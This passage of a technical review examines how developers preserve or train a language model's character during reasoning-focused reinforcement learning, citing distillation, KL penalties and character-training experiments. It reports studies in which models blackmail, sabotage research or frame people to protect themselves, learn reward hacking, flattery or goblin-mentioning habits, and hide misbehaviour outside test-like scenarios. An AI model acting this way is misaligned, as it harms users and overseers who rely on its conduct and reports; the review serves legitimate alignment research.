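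More importantly, this test measured learning, not persona. All the evidence that added data protects a model comes from supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, mostly with one run per setting.

A defence that works in supervised fine-tuning can fail in reinforcement learning, as their tests of preventive steering show. This method adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. In supervised fine-tuning it was among the best defences, reducing broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by 96.6% on average. In the GRPO test, it prevented the model from learning at all, and at the strength used in the supervised experiments it cut accuracy to 38.3%. The model probably couldn't produce enough good samples while it was being steered towards evil. Added data has no such obvious problem in reinforcement learning,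 but its protective effect there still needs to be tested.

### Training on samples to match an earlier checkpoint

Replaying a model's old answers can make it worse, even when the answers are perfect samples of its behaviour. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on responses sampled from the same model. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

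The paper's explanation is sampling noise. Suppose a model chooses "Sure" over "Yes" 60% of the time. In supervised training, a sample of "Sure" raises its log-odds by 0.4 units and a sample of "Yes" lowers them by 0.6. These changes cancel on average, but a finite batch rarely contains exactly 60% "Sure", so the model's preference shifts. The recorded samples then no longer come from the current model. Chen and colleagues likewise found that answers generated only once, before training, didn't prevent forgetting.

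On-policy distillation avoids this by drawing new samples from the student, the model in training, and scoring every token with a fixed teacher:

$$\hat A_t=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

The algorithm then uses this score as the advantage in an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. If the student matches the teacher, every advantage is zero and the update leaves the model unchanged, whatever the batch contains.

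Suppose the teacher opens its reply to an upset student with comfort 95% of the time, but after reasoning training the model does so only 40% of the time. A comforting opening gets an advantage of +0.86, and any other opening gets −2.48. The average over the model's own samples is −1.14, which is the negative of the KL divergence from the model to the teacher.

Distilling from an earlier checkpoint applies the KL penalty alone, with that checkpoint as the reference and no reward. Thinking Machines notes that in code which already has a KL penalty, switching to distillation can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher. Removing the reward makes a large difference, though, because during reinforcement learning a weak penalty fails to prevent a new persona whenever that persona brings enough extra reward. Distillation has no such reward, so the weight on the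 penalty no longer determines the trade-off between accuracy and character.

The scores also show where a mistake begins. In an example from the post, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin this mistake but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. The scores would probably follow the same pattern for a change of persona.

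The method scores each token separately, so it doesn't penalise early tokens for divergence that comes later. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement. But *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a paper on the method's failures, describes the token-level version as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

On-policy distillation may also reduce variety because, like the usual KL penalty, it penalizes the student only slightly for dropping some of the teacher's habits. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds a KL term in the opposite direction wherever the teacher is uncertain. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight samples by 1.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the size of the student. The same change might matter for character, since a distilled assistant could settle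 on a few of the many ways a warm assistant can be kind.

### Restoring chat behaviour after fine-tuning

Thinking Machines ran the main test of an earlier checkpoint as a teacher. It wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. It then measured knowledge with questions about the company, and chat behaviour with IF-eval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

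To limit forgetting, it mixed in chat data consisting of Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection. Using at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B worked less well, which again suggests that a model's own answers limit forgetting better. Models trained with low-rank adapters learned less about the documents and still lost chat behaviour.

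Finally, Thinking Machines distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on the Tulu 3 prompts, without using the documents:

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed model had lost. The model's knowledge score also rose, perhaps because it got better at answering questions in general. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between learning something new and distilling from an earlier version of the model, so that it could keep learning without losing its behaviour.

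This is only indirect evidence about a reasoning model's persona. The damage came from supervised training on documents, which usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. IF-eval would also miss a change from patient to curt as long as the model kept following instructions. The mixed model had lost only six points before distillation, so the table doesn't show whether distillation could restore a model as badly damaged as the one trained on documents alone.

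There are still reasons to expect the method to be useful. It takes little compute, because the teacher gives feedback on every token instead of one score per response. Thinking Machines trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into the original base model in fewer than ten steps. In another test, it distilled using 5,120 sampled responses to a single mathematics prompt, and the student still came close to the teacher on competition problems. If character transfers between prompts as easily as mathematical skill did there, a small set of conversations might be enough to restore it.

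### Distillation between training stages in GLM-5

Z.ai made this kind of distillation the last stage of post-training for GLM-5. It had trained the model on one objective after another and found that this can gradually erode earlier abilities. It used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set, and mixed these prompts together. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage.

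The loss is the same as in GLM-5's reasoning stage, except that the log ratio between teacher and student replaces the usual advantage. The teacher scores each response directly, so Z.ai could sample one response per prompt instead of 32. It used batches of 1,024.

A student that already matches its teacher may still be updated, because Z.ai computed the teacher's probabilities with its inference software and the student's with its training software. If the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the training software gave it 0.20, the advantage would be 0.41 even for identical models. Z.ai plans to compute both with the training software in future.

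Z.ai reports that the stage quickly recovers earlier skills but gives no scores from before and after, so its report is weak evidence of how well the method works. It is good evidence that a large developer finds the method practical. GLM-5 is also a good model to check for an effect on persona, because Z.ai removed the KL penalty from its reasoning training and later trained it to be more empathetic and natural in conversation.

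Other large developers distil from several teachers for a different purpose, which is to give the student new skills. DeepSeek used the method to combine separately trained experts into DeepSeek-V4, according to the same survey, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes more than ten specialist teachers for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This kind of distillation would preserve an earlier persona only if one of the teachers still had it and taught the student on ordinary conversations.

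The same condition applies to GLM-5. Its general reinforcement learning came after its reasoning stage, so the checkpoint from that general stage would already include any change of character that reasoning training caused and later training didn't repair. To recover the persona from before reinforcement learning, a developer would need to use the supervised checkpoint as the teacher on conversations, and would lose any conversational improvements from later training.

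## Intervention experiments: mixing character training into reinforcement learning

A developer can reward the persona they want rather than only preserve an earlier one. They can add conversations to the reasoning run and score the replies for character, or attach persona instructions to the mathematics problems. They can also train the character in a separate stage, before or after the reasoning stage. Each design has produced promising results, but none of the experiments below measures the default Assistant's manner before and after a long reasoning run.

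### What each design adds to the gradient

Suppose a share α of the training prompts are conversations, and a rubric or preference model scores the replies. Leaving out any penalty, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{J}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{maths}}[r_{\text{verifier}}]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{chat}}[r_{\text{character}}]$$

and its gradient is a weighted sum of one gradient for right answers and one for good character. In the example of the two tutors, if 5% of the prompts come from upset students and a comforting reply earns 1, replacing the kind tutor with the cold one lowers the objective by 0.045, hundreds of times as much as a KL penalty on mathematics prompts did. The reward can also rebuild a character that has already slipped, as long as the model still sometimes samples a reply worth rewarding.

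GRPO can magnify tiny differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a rubric gives half the replies 0.60 and the other half 0.62, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if a verifier had failed the first half and passed the second. A trivial or mistaken preference in the rubric can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

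Persona instructions on mathematics problems leave the reward unchanged. With p for the instruction and V for the verifier's 0-or-1 score, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,p)}[V(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,p)\big)\Big]$$

The model now practises answering correctly in many characters, and the penalty compares it with the reference model playing the same character. But nothing rewards staying in character. Suppose the reference model, told to be a kindergartener, stays in character 80% of the time, and answers correctly 10% of the time when in character and 50% of the time when it breaks character. By the persona-mixture formula, the in-character share of responses falls to 44% as β approaches 0.

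A separate character stage adds nothing to the gradient of the reasoning stage. If the character stage comes first, it changes the starting model and, if there is a KL penalty, usually the reference model too. A firmly established character also appears in more of the samples, so reinforcement learning has fewer samples that show other characters to amplify. But without a KL penalty (β = 0), no term in the objective would restore the character if it drifted. If the character stage comes last, it can correct such drift but may weaken reasoning skill. Training everything together avoids choosing an order, and DeepSeek-V3.2 combined reasoning, agent and alignment tasks in one stage.

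### Character prompts in the same run

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested a joint run at OpenAI. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply.

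These conversations replaced 5% of OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. The baseline used the same amount of compute on the standard data alone. Three further runs changed which conversations the model saw or what earned reward:

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | Traits | Better on 44 of 53 independent tests, by 9.1 points on average |
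| Health only | Traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| All except health and science | Traits | Gains across 10 health and mental-health tests |
| All domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

In the health-only run, the score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although no coding conversation had received a trait reward. The helpfulness run used the same conversations as the main run, so the gains came from rewarding the traits rather than from merely seeing the conversations.

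The model with character training scored no worse than the baseline on the ability tests, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, was higher (30.5% versus 23.4%). Conversations about honesty and fairness seem unlikely to help that much with software. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the error bars cover variation between test samples but not between repeated training runs. An unlucky baseline would make every model compared with it look better, but this is a less likely explanation for the alignment results, because the helpfulness run did no better than the baseline on those tests.

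Part of the improvement came from an increase in refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. On the 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

The trained model was also harder to prompt out of character. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful adviser affected both models about equally. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trained model, but Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it with a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any long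 reinforcement-learning run might have given the same protection.

This is strong evidence that a small share of rewarded conversations can shape a model's values during a larger run. It is weaker evidence about manner, since most of the 15 traits concern honesty, caution and fairness, which a curt assistant could also have. The experiment varied the data rather than the KL penalty, so it can't show whether the two methods would work better together.

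### Persona instructions on mathematics problems

Oh and colleagues tested persona instructions by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a low-rank adapter. The model made one pass through GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, generating eight samples of up to 512 tokens each for every problem. The ordinary run used only the problems. The PerMix-RLVR run added a system prompt to each problem, drawn at random from 25 personas, including a statistician, a grandmother, a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter. The tests used 16 other personas.

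The role-play evaluation used PersonaGym, a benchmark that asks a model questions in an assigned character. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions, and GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The accuracy figures are averages over the 16 personas unless a row names a specific persona.

| | Before training | Ordinary run | PerMix-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 86.1% | 86.4% |
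| MATH500 | 42.5% | 46.8% | 47.1% |
| MATH500, best persona | 46.0% | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| MATH500, worst persona | 28.6% | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.7% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Role-play: consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Role-play: typical language | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Role-play: average of five scores | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |

The clearest benefit is in mathematics. The two trained models had nearly the same mean accuracy on MATH500, but PerMix-RLVR did much better with the least helpful persona. This is expected from the theory, because tilting helps most where the reference model rarely succeeds. At β = 0.5, for example, success rates of 20% and 40% under two personas would become 65% and 83%, so the worse persona's rate would rise from half of the better one's to nearly four-fifths. The lower AIME score means little, since the gap is less than one problem out of 30.

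The role-play results are weaker than they look. Allowing for rounding, every PersonaGym score in the paper is a multiple of 1/32, as it would be if two judges each gave one whole-number grade to each of 16 personas. If so, the drop from 3.19 to 3.06 after ordinary training is a total of four grade points across 32 grades, and the advantage of PerMix-RLVR over the ordinary run is 11 points. Oh and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. If grades typically vary by about one point, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 0.25, so the drop could easily be noise and the advantage is only suggestive.

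Ordinary training also didn't make role-play worse overall. The average of the five scores rose slightly. The score for staying civil under provocation went up, but the model used less persona-typical language. The ordinary run may therefore have made the model sound less like its characters, but these results don't support the broader claim that it became less expressive in general.

Supervised training did more harm. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's original solutions lowered the model's consistency score to 2.53. When Oh and colleagues instead trained on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in each persona's voice, the score rose to 3.31, but average accuracy on MATH500 was only 37.4%. PerMix-RLVR kept the model in character without this loss of accuracy, and it didn't require solutions written in a persona's voice.

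When told to play a kindergartener and asked for the distance between two points, the original model stayed in character and gave up, explaining that its teacher had only taught the numbers 1 to 10. A verifier scores that answer 0. The model from the ordinary run also began in character, talking about toy cars, but then applied Pythagoras' theorem and failed to simplify the result. The PerMix-RLVR model credited the hard step to a friend who is good at mathematics and reached the right answer. These are single samples, but they illustrate why rewards from a verifier tend to favour characters who can solve the problem, and how a model can sometimes follow the persona instruction and still answer correctly.

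Both runs included a KL penalty, and the paper doesn't give its weight. Without a run at β = 0, it is impossible to tell whether the persona instructions alone would preserve role-play. The penalty may have helped by keeping each character close to the reference model's version of it.

A bigger limitation here is that PersonaGym, like other role-play tests, doesn't measure the default Assistant's character. The Assistant could become colder while the model's portrayal of Harry Potter stayed the same. A developer could try adding a description of the Assistant's character to some of the mathematics problems, but Oh and colleagues did not test this, and the verifier would still give full marks to a cold but correct answer.

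### Training a character before the reasoning stage

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete recipe for a separate character stage. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt each of 11 characters, from loving and poetic to sarcastic and secretly malicious. The recipe has three steps:

1. Write a constitution, which here is a list of about ten statements in the first person, such as a willingness to tease the user gently.
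2. Have a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer prompts in that character, and have the model in training answer them in its usual manner. Use DPO to make the first kind of answer more likely than the second.
3. Have the resulting model write about its own character and hold conversations with a copy of itself, then fine-tune it on 12,000 of these texts.

The DPO step also included a KL penalty for stability, so a KL penalty can be used when training a character into a model as well as when preserving one.

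To see how deep the change went, they told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves. A classifier then guessed the character from the answer. The trained characters survived this better on average than characters set by a system prompt or by steering the model's activations. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, shows how often the character came back:

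| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After all three steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This second test is relevant to reasoning models because a long, dry reasoning trace also lacks the character's voice. A model that can return to its character after someone else's reply might also do so after thousands of tokens of algebra. This is a guess, because Maiya and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning after the character stage.

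They also developed a measure of manner that doesn't rely on a questionnaire. The model receives two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and must adopt one without saying which. A judge then decides which trait the reply shows. After 25,000 such choices, each of about 150 traits has a ranking. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so their characters became much more similar. Running the same test before and after reasoning training could reveal a change in character that accuracy scores would miss.

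The paper reports almost no loss of ability except in the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But its table shows that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the character devoted to human flourishing. Both drops are about four standard errors.

### Anthropic's constitution documents

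Anthropic has trained models on written principles for several years. Its *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes having a model revise its own answers, then using a model's judgements in reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that character training became an explicit stage of Anthropic's fine-tuning with Claude 3. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published a constitution of more than 35,000 tokens in January 2026, after an employee had confirmed that a leaked version was part of Claude's training.

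*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses such material. The researchers tested models in fictional scenarios where a model, acting on its own with tools, can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or its goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of a model declining very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training it on the same examples, rewritten so that the model also reasoned about its values, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

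Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice was more efficient, even though these conversations looked nothing like the tests. It took 3 million tokens of them to reduce misbehaviour to about 1%, and 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests to do the same. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour was 19% without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution.

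They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before any chat training. Using a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In persona terms, this gives good AI characters more weight before later training picks one out. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so some separation between the two remained.

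It matters most for a reasoning model that such gains last. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and put all four through the same reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing admirable behaviour.

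But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so every update somewhat reinforced the good character. Kutasov and colleagues chose those tasks because they were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The result shows that the effects of constitution documents and harmlessness training add to each other, but not that the documents would preserve a character through thousands of updates on mathematics, where the reward doesn't depend on character. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports better behaviour, but it also changed other parts of the training. Kutasov and colleagues say they wouldn't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

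### Characters that spread too little or too far

A model could learn to be kind only in conversations where kindness is rewarded. Claude 4 had a version of this problem. Nearly all of its harmlessness training took place in ordinary chats without tools, and the training didn't carry over well to tests where the model acted through tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats. Scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

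Training a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test can hide misbehavior that appears elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who rewards character on a narrow set of conversations should therefore test the model's character in very different situations, including in the middle of a coding task.

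OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reinforcement learning reward for replies that suited "Nerdy", an optional personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to be higher for replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which makes these mentions nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

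The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, the same proportional increase in two settings means the same shift in log-odds, as one would expect if both settings depend on some of the same parameters. OpenAI also found many of these words in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. When a developer reuses a model's outputs as training examples, a habit from one run can enter the next model's starting point. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy style.

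Even a KL penalty with a fixed reference would probably have done little to limit the goblins. If the share of replies mentioning them rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the divergence would be only 0.036 nats, and at β = 0.04 the penalty would be 0.0014. A slightly higher reward for replies that mention them would easily outweigh it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues benefited from the same kind of spread when their health conversations improved behaviour on coding tests. Nobody can yet reliably predict which habits will spread. Variety in the training data seems to help good behaviour spread, as Kutasov and colleagues argue, but mentions of goblins spread from a very narrow source. Perhaps the difference is that a turn of phrase fits into almost any reply, whereas refusing to blackmail someone requires the model to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

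### Faults in the character reward

No program can check whether a reply is kind, so a model has to judge it, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. Goblins were a harmless case, but the same process could teach flattery or feigned concern, which users and judges may find harder to recognise as faults.

OpenAI's account also shows how long such a fault can last. Users complained about an overfamiliar manner after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI measured a rise in mentions of goblins that November. It found the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. It then removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but it still had to prompt GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures in Codex, its coding tool.

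A positive target still has an advantage over a KL penalty on mathematics, because it acts on the conversations where users meet the character and doesn't hold back the reasoning. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept its share of the run to 5%, but that was enough to change behaviour on dozens of tests, so a small share doesn't make a bad reward safe. A KL penalty on the same conversations would limit large exploits, though the goblin example suggests that it wouldn't prevent small habits.

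The strongest results here come from companies testing their own models, partly with internal tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that details of Anthropic's training systems may matter in ways they haven't documented, and call for other laboratories to replicate the work. Maiya and colleagues have released their code, training data and models, with restricted access for risky characters. An outside group could train those models with GRPO on mathematics, with and without a KL penalty, and then repeat the tests of whether the character survives.
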